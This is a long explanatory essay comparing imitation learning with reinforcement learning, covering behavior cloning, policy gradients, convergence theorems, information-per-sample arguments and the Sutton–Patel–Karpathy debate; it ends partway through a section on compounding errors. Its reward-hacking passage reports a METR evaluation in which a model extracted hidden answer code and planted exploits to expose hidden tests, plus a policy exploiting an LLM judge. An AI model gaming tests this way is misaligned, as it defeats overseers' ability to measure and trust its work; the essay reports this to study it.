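# When Copying Human Demonstrations Is Enough: Imitation Learning and Reinforcement Learning Compared

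## What imitation and reinforcement learning each optimize

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning (RL) both train a computer system to make a series of decisions. Each produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation and is usually a neural network. Imitation learning trains the policy to copy the actions in demonstrations, which are records of someone doing the task. RL trains the policy to increase a reward, a number that measures how well an attempt went, normally by trying actions and making those that score well more likely.

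Imitation learning and reinforcement learning (RL) are both decades old. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau drove a Carnegie Mellon test vehicle, recorded coarse camera images paired with his steering angles, and trained a small neural network to predict the angle from the image. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) calls this the seminal work of imitation learning. In 1989, Christopher Watkins described Q-learning, one of the classic RL algorithms. Developers now usually train large language models with imitation first and then RL. Researchers disagree about which method is preferable, partly because of what each one optimizes.

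### A car, a road and a fallen branch

Take a toy car that has to drive ten steps along a road. The *state*, written x, is what its camera shows at a given step. The *action*, a, is either "steer left" or "steer right", a simplification that Bagnell also uses. The policy π(a | x) gives the probability of each action for each picture. Once the car has acted, the world supplies the next picture according to probabilities of its own, which the learner usually does not know. The number of steps is the *horizon*, H, here 10. The designer sets a reward of 1 for each step that leaves the car on the road and 0 for any other. The *expected return* is the average total reward over many drives with the same policy:

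J(π) = E(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) define the problem this way in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, and Murphy (2024) does essentially the same in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview.

Suppose the road is easy except at step six, where a branch lies across the middle. Passing it on the left always works, but passing on the right puts the car in the ditch four times out of ten, and a car in the ditch earns nothing for steps six to ten. A policy that always goes left has J = 10, and one that always goes right has J = 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 8. Suppose also that we have recordings of a hundred human drives, and that in seventy of them the driver passed on the right out of habit.

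### The two objectives

Behavior cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It searches for the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability, adding up over every record i and every step h:

maximize Σᵢ Σₕ log π(aₕ | xₕ)

The loss uses logarithms because the probability of a whole recorded drive is a product of the probability of the first picture, the policy's probability for each action, and the world's probability for each next picture. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and the picture terms can be dropped because changing the policy doesn't affect them. Foster and colleagues point out that cloning with this loss is therefore maximum likelihood estimation over entire drives, even though the formula scores one action at a time. Cloning this way needs no model of the road, no trial drives and no reward.

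At the branch, the sum is 70 log p + 30 log(1 − p), where p is the probability of going right, and it is largest at p = 0.7. The copy therefore goes right as often as the people did, and its return is the same as theirs, 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 10 = 8.6. *NFT* (2025) states the general result that maximizing likelihood is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the distribution of the data and that of the policy. More recordings would make the estimate of 0.7 more precise, but they would not move it towards zero. About 28 of the hundred drives will have ended in the ditch, and these count as much as the others because the records contain no rewards. Foster and colleagues therefore allow the demonstrator to be any policy, good or bad, and judge the copy by how far it falls short of the demonstrator, J(demonstrator) − J(copy).

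Whether a policy reproduces the variety in its demonstrations depends on how it is designed. Stanford's lecture slides *Imitation Learning* warn that demonstrators may do the same thing in different ways. If some steer left around a branch and others steer right, a policy that outputs a single steering angle and is trained to minimize squared error does best by predicting the average, which leads straight into the branch. A policy that outputs probabilities for different steering angles avoids this.

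The RL objective is to maximize J(π). In the example, the solution is p = 0, with a return of 10, regardless of what the drivers did. But to find it, the car must try both sides and go into the ditch often enough to establish that the right side is worse.

### How close the two gradients are

In practice, both methods improve a network by making many small changes to its parameters. For a whole sequence of actions y, the gradient ∇log π(y) is the parameter change that most increases the probability of y. The cloning update is the average of this gradient over the demonstrations.

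For RL, start from J = Σ π(y) r(y), the sum over all possible sequences of probability times reward. Differentiating, and using the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, gives

∇J = average, over the policy's own attempts, of r(y) × ∇log π(y)

This is the policy gradient. It has the same core as the cloning update, so one can read it as cloning the policy's own attempts, each weighted by its reward. A ten-point drive gets twice the weight of a five-point drive. Most implementations also subtract a baseline, such as the average return, and call the difference the advantage. With a baseline of 8.6, a drive that clears the branch has an advantage of +1.4 and a drive into the ditch has −3.6, so training makes bad attempts less likely.

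Several papers on language models describe cloning as a special case of RL. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats it as a policy gradient on a fixed dataset with the advantage fixed at 1. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that the baseline is fixed at zero, so an example the model already gets right receives the same weight as one it nearly always gets wrong. It proposes using the model's current success rate as the baseline instead.

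*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how to rewrite cloning as an average over the policy's own attempts. The reward is 1 when an attempt is identical to the demonstration and 0 otherwise, divided by the probability of the attempt. If the policy would produce the demonstration once in a hundred tries, that one success gets a weight of 100. Wu and colleagues attribute poor generalization to this weight and cancel it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's own probability. On a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 15.9% to 18.0%, and the modified loss raised it to 31.6%. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, which started near 1%, ordinary fine-tuning reached 3.2% and the modified loss reached 4.7%. The change seems to help most when the model already has much of the skill.

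The cloning gradient described as "excessively large" is large relative to RL's gradient, but it is bounded. A formula in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) implies that cloning's upward gradient on the network's raw score for the demonstrated token is 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so it can never exceed 1. At p = 0.01, this gradient is 0.99, while a policy gradient that rewards only this token averages p(1 − p), or about 0.01. Cloning therefore moves fastest where the policy is furthest from the demonstrator, while RL gets almost no signal from a success the policy hardly ever produces.

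Despite the resemblance, imitation and RL also differ in the states they train on. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* notes that the contexts in fine-tuning still come from the demonstrations, however one rewrites the average over actions. A cloned car trains only on pictures that human drivers saw, while an RL car trains on the pictures its own steering produces, including the view from the edge of the road. This difference is why copying errors can build up as the horizon grows. Offline RL falls between the two. It uses a fixed set of records, but the records include rewards, so training can favor the drives that went well.

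### Human text as demonstration

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In Foster and colleagues' formulation, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the "world" appends that token to the text. The standard training objective of language models is then the same, term for term, as the cloning objective above. *PRISE* (2024), a paper on robot control, draws the same equivalence and notes that text is simpler because its history is just past tokens, whereas a robot must handle camera images and a physical world with an internal state.

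Existing text also provides ready-made demonstrations. Stanford's slides treat the message "Hi, how are you?" as a state, with "Great!" and "Meh" among the possible actions. They list texting alongside driving as activities in which people already produce demonstrations that can be recorded. Nobody produces such demonstrations for a walking four-legged robot. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the pretraining and fine-tuning of language models as mainly imitation learning, and attributes the dominance of plain next-token prediction to its simplicity and scalability.

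The analogy is less exact about the demonstrator, because millions of people wrote the text, and they were arguing, joking, selling things or taking notes. The mathematics still applies, because the "expert policy" may be any distribution over continuations, so the demonstrator becomes a blend of everyone who might have written the text so far. But this blend has no goal, and therefore no J, so Foster and colleagues have to add a reward function from outside, such as a score for answering questions correctly, before they can discuss performance. The branch example also applies to text. If seven in ten writers in some context repeat a mistake, a faithful copy repeats it seven times in ten, unless the prompt distinguishes the more careful writers.

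Writers also know things that are not on the page. In another of Stanford's examples, someone who knows about last weekend's basketball game answers a greeting by asking how it went. A model given only the greeting cannot work out when that question is appropriate, so training can teach it at most how often people ask such things.

### What "principled optimality" means

The claim that RL is optimal in principle has two parts, one of which concerns the objective. Bagnell remarks that in driving the real aim is often to avoid a crash, which differs from choosing the same actions as the teacher. Cloning optimizes the match with the teacher's actions and affects crashes only indirectly. RL optimizes J, which is the goal itself if the reward measures what the designer wants.

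The other part is a guarantee: some RL algorithms provably reach the best policy. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved the classic case. Q-learning keeps a table with one entry Q(x, a) for each pair of state and action, an estimate of the total future reward after taking that action and acting as well as possible from then on. After each step the algorithm moves the entry a fraction α of the way towards a better estimate:

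new Q(x, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(x, a) + α × (r + γ × the highest Q in the next state)

Here γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A task that is certain to end, like the ten-step drive, doesn't need it. At the branch, the entry for "left" approaches 5 and the entry for "right" approaches 3, and the car picks the larger. The theorem is that the whole table converges to the true values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, α shrinks at a suitable rate, and every action is tried infinitely many times in every state. Watkins and Dayan concede that this last condition is strong, but add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy in their random setting under a weaker one.

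Comparable results for policy gradient methods came much later. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) showed that these methods converge to the best policy when the gradients are exact and the policy has a separate parameter for each state and action. One variant, the natural policy gradient, comes within ε of the optimum in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the number of states. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is at most 2,000 updates. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) showed that the ordinary version's gap from the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates, provided that every state can occur as a starting state.

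All of these results rest on assumptions:

- The learner explores enough. Q-learning needs endless repetition of every action everywhere. Ordinary policy gradients need starting states that cover the situations a good policy would visit, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that first-order methods cannot escape this dependence even with exact gradients.
- The reward is correct. Behind this stands the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, on which any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for that to hold, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points to goals that fall outside them, namely those with outcomes that one cannot compare or measure on a common scale.
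- There is enough data. The theorems concern infinitely many trials, or exact gradients that a real learner has to estimate from samples.
- The policy can represent the solution. A look-up table can. Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations, and according to *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) the look-up-table result for ordinary policy gradients does not carry over to simplified, feature-based policies without further assumptions.

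Foster and colleagues show that cloning also has a guarantee: if the policy class contains the demonstrator, the copy's behavior converges to the demonstrator's as the number of records grows. For the toy car, that means 8.6 instead of 10.

### Where the stages of language-model training fit

Pretraining is behavior cloning, in form, of a large and mostly human text collection. The result is a base model, which continues text.

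Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same loss but trains on demonstrations chosen to show the desired behavior. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), for instance, each example pairs a problem with an expert solution, and training raises the probability of that solution token by token.

RL from human feedback (RLHF) optimizes a reward. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and RL trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Wu and colleagues credit InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, with popularizing supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF.

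RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the preference model with an automatic check, such as a correct final answer or a passed software test. Every attempt that passes typically earns the same reward, regardless of the steps it took.

Distillation trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes the plain version, in which the student does SFT on text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities on it. The student copies the teacher in both versions, but the teacher may have gained its skill through RL. In that case, the student's success is evidence for distillation but doesn't show whether copying people would have been enough.

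## The argument for choosing what works over what is optimal in theory

The best policy for the toy car earns 10 points a drive, while a faithful copy of its drivers earns 8.6. Only RL has the 10-point policy as its solution, so in theory it should win every such comparison. The case for using imitation anyway runs as follows:

1. A proof that a method finds the best policy holds only where the proof's assumptions hold.
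2. A practical task has a threshold. Its users need a system that does the job well enough, and seldom need the best policy that could exist.
3. Every project has a budget of demonstrations, trial runs, computing power, working time and tolerable accidents.
4. The sensible comparison is therefore between what each method attains on that budget, and a method that clears the threshold beats one that would clear it only after unlimited trials.

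These premises are hard to dispute, but when a theorem's assumptions don't hold, that alone is no reason to expect the method to fail. Q-learning's convergence guarantee requires trying every action infinitely often. Nobody has ever done that, and versions of Q-learning have still learned to play many video games well. The conclusion also isn't about imitation, and whether copying people works better depends on the task, the threshold and the budget.

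In the toy car example, the better method depends on the score required. If the threshold is 8 points, a hundred recorded drives are enough, because the copy earns 8.6. If the threshold is 9.5, no number of recordings will be enough, while RL needs very few trials. A car that passes the branch on the right ten times has a 0.6% chance of staying out of the ditch every time, so ten passes are almost always enough to discover the danger. They also put about four cars in the ditch, which costs nothing in a simulator, but few projects with real cars could afford it.

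### Ten menus with twenty entries each

The toy car is an easy case for trial and error because it has two options and one place where the choice matters. Suppose instead that a program has to click through ten menus, each with twenty entries, only one of which is right. The program earns a reward of 1 only if it gets all ten right.

A program that clicks at random succeeds with probability (1/20)¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹³. At a thousand attempts per second, the first success takes about 325 years on average. Policy-gradient training doesn't improve the program before then, because it weights each attempt by its reward, and every reward so far is zero. The convergence theorem for Q-learning covers this task, but convergence would take too long to be practical. A program that has learned from demonstrations and picks the right entry 98% of the time succeeds with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

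These numbers depend on assumptions that favor copying. One is that the program earns a reward only for finishing the whole task. If it earned a point for each correct menu in a row, it could find the right entry in the first menu after about twenty random tries, move on to the second, and finish the task in about two hundred. The example also assumes that someone could already do the task and recorded it, that the copier's errors are independent, and that the task has only ten steps. A copier that is 98% accurate at each step would complete a hundred-step task only 13% of the time.

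A copier can be useful even if it is often wrong. One that is right half the time at each menu completes all ten about once in 1,024 attempts, or about once per second at the same speed, which is often enough for RL to learn from. A forum discussion, *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity*, gives a similar example with a task that takes twenty correct steps. A model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts, which is too rare to be of practical use. If RL raises the rate per step to 90%, the model completes the task 12% of the time. One participant objected that such gains soon reach a ceiling if all RL does is make a model reliable at steps it could already sometimes take. This may be true, but the improvement still matters to a user who needs the whole task done.

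### Irpan's complaint of 2018

For years, deep RL (RL with neural networks) fell short of its promise in practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Alex Irpan (2018) collected the evidence while working on robotics at Google. Rainbow DQN, then one of the best descendants of Q-learning, needed 18 million frames to match the median human score across 57 Atari games. That is about 83 hours of play, for games that most people pick up within minutes. Irpan also trained a policy to balance a simulated pendulum, one of the simplest control tasks. He ran the same program ten times, changing only the random seed, and three runs failed. When he looked for practical products that used deep RL, the best he could find were two Google projects.

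Irpan argued that RL can in theory work for anything, but that because it is so general, it makes little use of what people already know about a particular problem. It therefore has to learn through many trials what a programmer could have written in. On Atari, a standard tree search beat a trained deep Q-network. Irpan admitted that this comparison was unfair, since the search could use the game's emulator to see what each move would do, but he added that "sometimes you just want the thing to work."

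This supports comparing methods by results, but it provides little evidence about imitation, because the methods that beat RL in Irpan's examples were mostly planners and classical control algorithms, which don't copy people. Irpan did recommend starting with supervised learning and using RL for fine-tuning, as the first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had done. He also applied the threshold argument in RL's favor, since an RL policy doesn't have to be the best possible if it is better than the human baseline. In one of his success stories, RL found state-of-the-art neural network designs after trying 12,800 candidates, without needing human examples. The reward was each network's accuracy, which was exactly what the researchers wanted and reflected even small improvements.

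The essay is now mainly of historical interest. Two years later, Tessler's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* listed methods that addressed most of Irpan's complaints, including ones that needed less data and ones that learned from human preferences. RL has since become a standard stage in training language models. Irpan's list of what makes RL easier remains more relevant than his complaints: plentiful experience that is easy to generate, a reward that is hard to game, and a short delay between action and consequence. Mathematics and programming exercises fit the first two well.

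### Optimal for the reward as written

Even with unlimited trials, RL finds the best policy for the reward the designer wrote down, which may not be what the designer wanted. The toy car earns a point for every step it spends on the road. If we give it a brake, it can stop before the branch and collect all 10 points without driving any farther.

Irpan describes a team that wanted a robot arm to lift a red block and stack it on a blue one. The team rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and in some runs the arm tipped the block over, which raises that face without lifting anything. In another of Irpan's examples, researchers at Salesforce trained a text summarizer to maximize ROUGE, an automatic measure of a summary's overlap with a human-written one. The RL model got the highest score but wrote broken fragments of sentences, so the researchers chose a different model.

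The same problem arose with a much more capable system in June 2026, when METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

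| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The report also doesn't establish that RL caused the cheating, since METR was testing a finished model, and METR notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat. But the results do show how much a score can differ from what it is meant to measure. The same attempts give 11 hours if dishonest passes don't count and more than 270 if they do. A developer who used such tests as a training reward without catching the cheating would be rewarding it.

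Replacing the tests with a judge doesn't necessarily help. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla researcher, described one failure to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025. Karpathy and his colleagues were using a language model to grade solutions to mathematics problems and training another model on the grades. The reward jumped to perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", but the judge gave them full marks because its training data had contained nothing like them. Researchers can train the judge to give this string zero, but Karpathy points out that the new judge will have other weak spots.

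Plain cloning copies people's mistakes, but it has no score to exploit. Its failures are also easier to foresee than those of an RL policy. Someone who watches the drivers can predict most of the cloned policy's mistakes, whereas an RL policy may do anything that scores well.

### How much a training signal can teach

The menu example also shows why copying can learn so quickly. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A demonstration picks one entry out of twenty, ten times over, which comes to 10 × log₂ 20, or about 43 bits. An attempt that ends in success or failure, with success probability p, conveys on average

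−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

Learning whether an attempt succeeded provides 1 bit of information when the chance of success is 50%, about 0.08 bits when it is 1%, and about four trillionths of a bit for an agent that clicks at random. The random agent needs the same 43 bits as one that copies demonstrations, but must gather them over ten trillion attempts.

Toby Ord applied this reasoning to language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so learning which one comes next provides at most about 16 bits. Since a partly trained model can already guess much of the text, the figure falls to about 3 bits for most of pretraining. In RL with a pass-or-fail check, the model gets at most one bit after writing a whole solution. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025,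 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, so one bit per solution is less than 0.0001 bits per token. On software tasks that take people an hour or more, an attempt might take a million tokens. Ord concludes that the shift to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Patel adds that even this is too favorable to RL early in training. He assumes that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation, so going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes as much as going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of these improvements happen while success is rare and each attempt provides almost no information. Even ignoring the computation needed to produce an attempt, RL approaches the information density of pretraining only near the end of training, when the model is already fairly good.

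Ord notes that his figures are upper limits, so a model may learn less from either method. He adds that graded rewards can convey more than one bit per attempt. Bits also differ in value. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board carries plenty of information that nobody needs, but it is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded. His best guess is that RL teaches narrow skills in depth, while imitation provides breadth.

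### Byrnes's case that imitation still does most of the work

In July 2026, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argued that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation, meaning pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. He considers RL's contribution large but imitation's far larger, and compares them to an elephant and Mount Everest. He counts a model that copies the reasoning of an RL-trained model as a product of RL, so his claim about human data isn't true merely by definition.

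Part of Byrnes's case is Ord's information argument. He estimates that even if RL with verifiable rewards took up half of the training computation, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. He also argues that because automatic checks cover a model's answer and not the wording of the reasoning it writes out first, a model shaped mainly by RL should drift towards reasoning that no person could read. Current models sometimes write oddly, but people can still mostly follow them. One reader objected that ordinary words may hide unusual thinking, as when a mathematician doesn't write down their intuition. Byrnes replied that he was claiming only that RL can't have completely transformed a model whose reasoning people can still read. He also notes that developers still buy human-written training examples, and he cites studies in which models without RL, given enough attempts, solved many of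 the same problems as models with it.

He then offers a way to divide the credit, which he calls "bits of selection". Each doubling of the probability of success counts as one bit:

bits = log₂(probability after training ÷ probability before)

Suppose a randomly initialized network would complete some task with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Imitation raises this to 0.1%, and RL raises it from 0.1% to 90%. Imitation then supplies log₂(10⁹⁷), or about 322 bits, and RL supplies log₂(900), or about 10 bits. These figures are invented, but imitation also supplies most of the bits in the menu task. The copier gains 43 bits by going from 1 in 10¹³ to 82%, and going from 82% to 99% would add about a quarter of a bit.

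The comparison depends largely on the choice of a logarithmic scale. Imitation contributes 0.1 percentage points and RL contributes 89.9. The logarithm is the better measure of how much searching the training has saved, but percentage points are closer to what a user would notice. Since the argument for choosing what works is about thresholds, it should use percentage points. By that measure, imitation fails in Byrnes's own example, and RL turns a useless system into a useful one. He accepts that this difference matters a great deal in practice.

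Several readers made the related objection that some bits are more valuable than others. A model learns many facts in pretraining, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for, while RL may mainly change its general reasoning and goals. One reader noted that reasoning and goals could take up very little information and still matter enormously, since a complete RL training program fits into about 500 lines of code.

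Others asked why companies would pay for RL if it taught so little. Byrnes responded by changing a heading that said an hour of RL contributes far less to a model's capabilities, so that it claimed only that RL conveys far less information. He thinks companies pay for RL because it makes a small change in just the places they care about. They could make the same change for less money by copying a model that already has the skill, and they do so when they can, but copying can't produce a model better than every existing one. Another reader pointed out that pretraining has diminishing returns. By his estimate, ten times more computation now removes only about 11% of the error that is still removable, so the next dollar may well improve a model more if spent on RL. Writing a program that checks an answer can also take much less work than writing out every step of a solution.

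How much companies spend on RL is uncertain. Byrnes first suggested that RL might use more than half of the training computation, then changed his guess to 20% after a reader questioned the figure. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that companies now spend more on RL than on pretraining, but he cited "what people say on Twitter" as his source.

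The number of bits in a training signal may also be a poor measure of how much the model changes. When an attempt succeeds, RL raises the probability of every token in it, so a single bit of reward can reinforce thousands of tokens that the model wrote. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, Beren Millidge (2026) wrote that the usual intuitions from information theory and older RL seem to fail for language models. He looks for the explanation in the signal-to-noise ratio at different stages of training. The information argument is therefore a good reason to begin with imitation, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much RL adds afterwards.

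### Sutton's objection to starting from people

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL and a winner of the Turing Award, thinks it is a mistake to begin with imitation. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, Patel asked him whether human text could give a model a good "prior", a set of initial beliefs about sensible ways to approach problems, which RL could then improve. Sutton said no. He argued that a prior has to be a belief about something that can turn out to be true or false. A language model learns what a person did in some situation, but in his view its training sets no goal that would make one reply better than another, so there is no right reply for a prior to be about. He also objected that a language model doesn't adjust when something unexpected happens.

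Sutton's other argument is historical. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* claims that methods that build in human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that improve with more computation. When Patel asked why one couldn't start with a language model and then learn from experience, Sutton conceded that nothing rules this out in principle. He said it has always gone badly in practice because researchers become attached to the human-knowledge approach, though he called that explanation speculation.

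David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton make a more measured case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that copying people is enough to reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level", but think that imitation alone probably cannot take a system beyond human ability in many important fields. High-quality human data is running out, and by definition it doesn't include new theorems or technologies. A system that copies people also picks up their habits of thought along with their knowledge. If it had been trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, it might have explained physical events by spirits, and correcting that would have required experiments rather than more copying.

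Silver and Sutton extend the criticism to RL that relies on human ratings. A rater who judges a cake recipe without tasting the cake can reward only what already seems good to them. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from consequences, such as the taste of the cake, an exam result or the measured strength of a material. Their main example is AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand human-written proofs and then produced a hundred million more through RL, using a program that checks proofs.

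### Patel's reply and Karpathy's ranking

Patel replies in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that imitation and RL are continuous. He describes next-token prediction as RL in which each attempt is one token long and the reward depends on how well the model predicted it. But he thinks the practical question is whether imitation helps a system start learning from real outcomes, not whether a language model has a "true" model of the world. Models trained with RL have won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and written working applications, and he argues that nobody could have trained them to do this from scratch. He borrows Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were a necessary step between water wheels and solar panels.

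Patel's argument about priors is more convincing. Once a developer attaches a reward, the prior can be right or wrong about how to get it. The copied car's habit of going right 70% of the time is a poor initial belief about how to get points, but trials can correct it. Sutton allowed that a model can have a goal in mathematics, where the aim is to find a proof, though he considers learning about the physical world a different matter. AlphaProof fits both positions, since it started from human work, as Patel would expect, and then generated a thousand times as many proofs of its own.

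Sutton's historical point is harder to answer. The argument for choosing what works assumes a fixed budget, but computing budgets have grown for decades, so the method that works best this year may be the wrong one to invest in. Patel concedes much of this. Even if language models reach human-level intelligence first, he expects the systems they build to follow Sutton's vision.

This disagreement has little to do with the theory of optimal policies. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that the world is so much more complex than any system in it that nothing can be called optimal. He prefers RL because it keeps learning. He also called language models both a positive and a negative example of his bitter lesson, because they used enormous amounts of computation but the supply of human text will eventually hold them back. He said that prior knowledge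 and learning "should be friends" but have been enemies in practice.

Karpathy criticizes both methods. He told Patel that RL is terrible, and that copying people, which came before it, was much worse. If a model makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the right answer, RL reinforces every token in those three, including the wrong turns the model took before it recovered. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". He knows of attempts to reward each step separately, but these usually need a judge, and a model can learn to exploit a judge, as the one that produced "dhdhdhdh" did.

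He had taken much the same position in earlier posts. The Decoder reported in *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* that he distrusted reward functions but still considered RL fine-tuning a step up from supervised fine-tuning. He prefers RL because, when a problem has a checkable answer, a developer can improve a model without an expert's solution to copy, and the model may find solutions that no person would have thought of. So Karpathy accepts most of the information argument but still ranks RL higher because of its results.

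### Sufficient, or only a good first stage

Most of the evidence so far supports using imitation first. In the menu example, a copier reaches a working policy before a random explorer does, and even a poor copier gives RL something to reinforce. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei also recommends imitation until a model sometimes succeeds, followed by RL on the model's own attempts, because a model has different strengths from the people it copies. He says researchers widely accept that RL teaches language models to solve mathematics word problems better than supervised fine-tuning on human-written solutions does.

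To show that imitation is sufficient, one also needs to know the threshold. If it is at or below what the demonstrators achieve, with some allowance for copying errors, a second stage is optional. For example, Karpathy recalls his astonishment that a base model could become a conversational assistant after a little fine-tuning on conversation-like text, while keeping what it had learned in pretraining. Someone who needs a model that holds a conversation may be able to stop there. If the threshold is above the demonstrators' level, as with the 9.5-point car, plain cloning of everything they did falls short.

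The contrast between a method that works and a "principled" one is also misleading, because cloning rests on a principle, maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood has a clear objective and, as Foster and colleagues showed, a guarantee of its own, though it has no direct connection with the reward. RL has that connection, but real projects seldom meet all the assumptions behind its theorems.

In RLHF, unlike in the usual comparison, RL is the method people choose because it works, even though maximum likelihood has the tidier theory. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out that using a separate reward model looks odd from first principles, because one could fit the language model directly to the preference data by maximum likelihood. Passing the data through a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but can't add any. Nevertheless, the strongest results come from the two-stage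 procedure of training a reward model and then using RL to optimize the language model against it.

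## Theory: how copying errors grow over a long task

A cloned policy trains only on situations its demonstrator encountered, so its errors can build up once it acts on its own. Bagnell gives the example of a driving game. The policy steers slightly differently from the human, the car leaves the center of the road, and the screen shows a view that is rare in the training data. The policy is more likely to make mistakes on unfamiliar views, so the car drifts farther and often ends up off the road.

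Theorists have worked out how fast such errors can add up as the horizon H grows. Their answers range from no growth to exponential growth, depending on what they assume about the task, the data and the policy.

### The cost of a first mistake

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss can grow with the square of the horizon. To see why, suppose that each step earns between 0 and 1 point and that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. Let ε be the average chance per step that the copy picks a different action from the demonstrator in situations from the demonstrator's runs.

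1. Until its first mistake, the copy does exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it loses nothing.
2. The chance that the first mistake comes at step h is at most εₕ, the copy's error rate at that step in the demonstrator's situations.
3. After the mistake, the copy may be somewhere the demonstrator never went, and ε gives no information about how it behaves there. At worst it loses all the remaining points, of which there are H − h + 1.
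4. The expected loss is therefore at most the sum of εₕ × (H − h + 1) over all steps. No step has more than H points left to lose, and the error rates add up to Hε, so the sum is at most H × Hε = εH².

One factor of H counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts the points at stake afterwards.

Suppose the copy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step task. If it never recovers from its first mistake, the probability that it is still on track after t steps is 0.99ᵗ. Summing this over the 100 steps gives about 63 good steps on average, so the copy loses about 37. If each mistake affects only the step on which it happens, the copy loses an average of 100 × 0.01 = 1 step.

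| Error rate per step | Length of task | Steps lost if the copy never recovers | Steps lost if each mistake costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1% | 200 | 114 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |

Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss at the lower error rate but only triples it at 1%, because the loss can't exceed the number of steps in the run.

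Foster and colleagues note that the loss does grow this fast in some tasks with only three states, so nobody can improve the bound using ε and H alone. But H may exaggerate the danger. Bagnell suggests treating H as an effective horizon, the number of steps over which one mistake can still do harm. If a swerve affects only the next 20 steps of a 10,000-step drive, the driver loses at most 20 points.

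### Recoverability and DAgger

The difference between the last two columns of the table is a matter of *recoverability*. Foster and colleagues define a number μ as the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards:

μ = the largest value of Q(x, demonstrator's action) − Q(x, a)

Q is the expected reward from the current step onwards, and the maximum covers every situation x, action a and step. For the toy car and a driver who always passes the branch on the left, μ is 5 − 3 = 2. On a mountain road without a barrier, a single wrong turn can lose all the reward for the rest of the drive, so μ can be as large as H.

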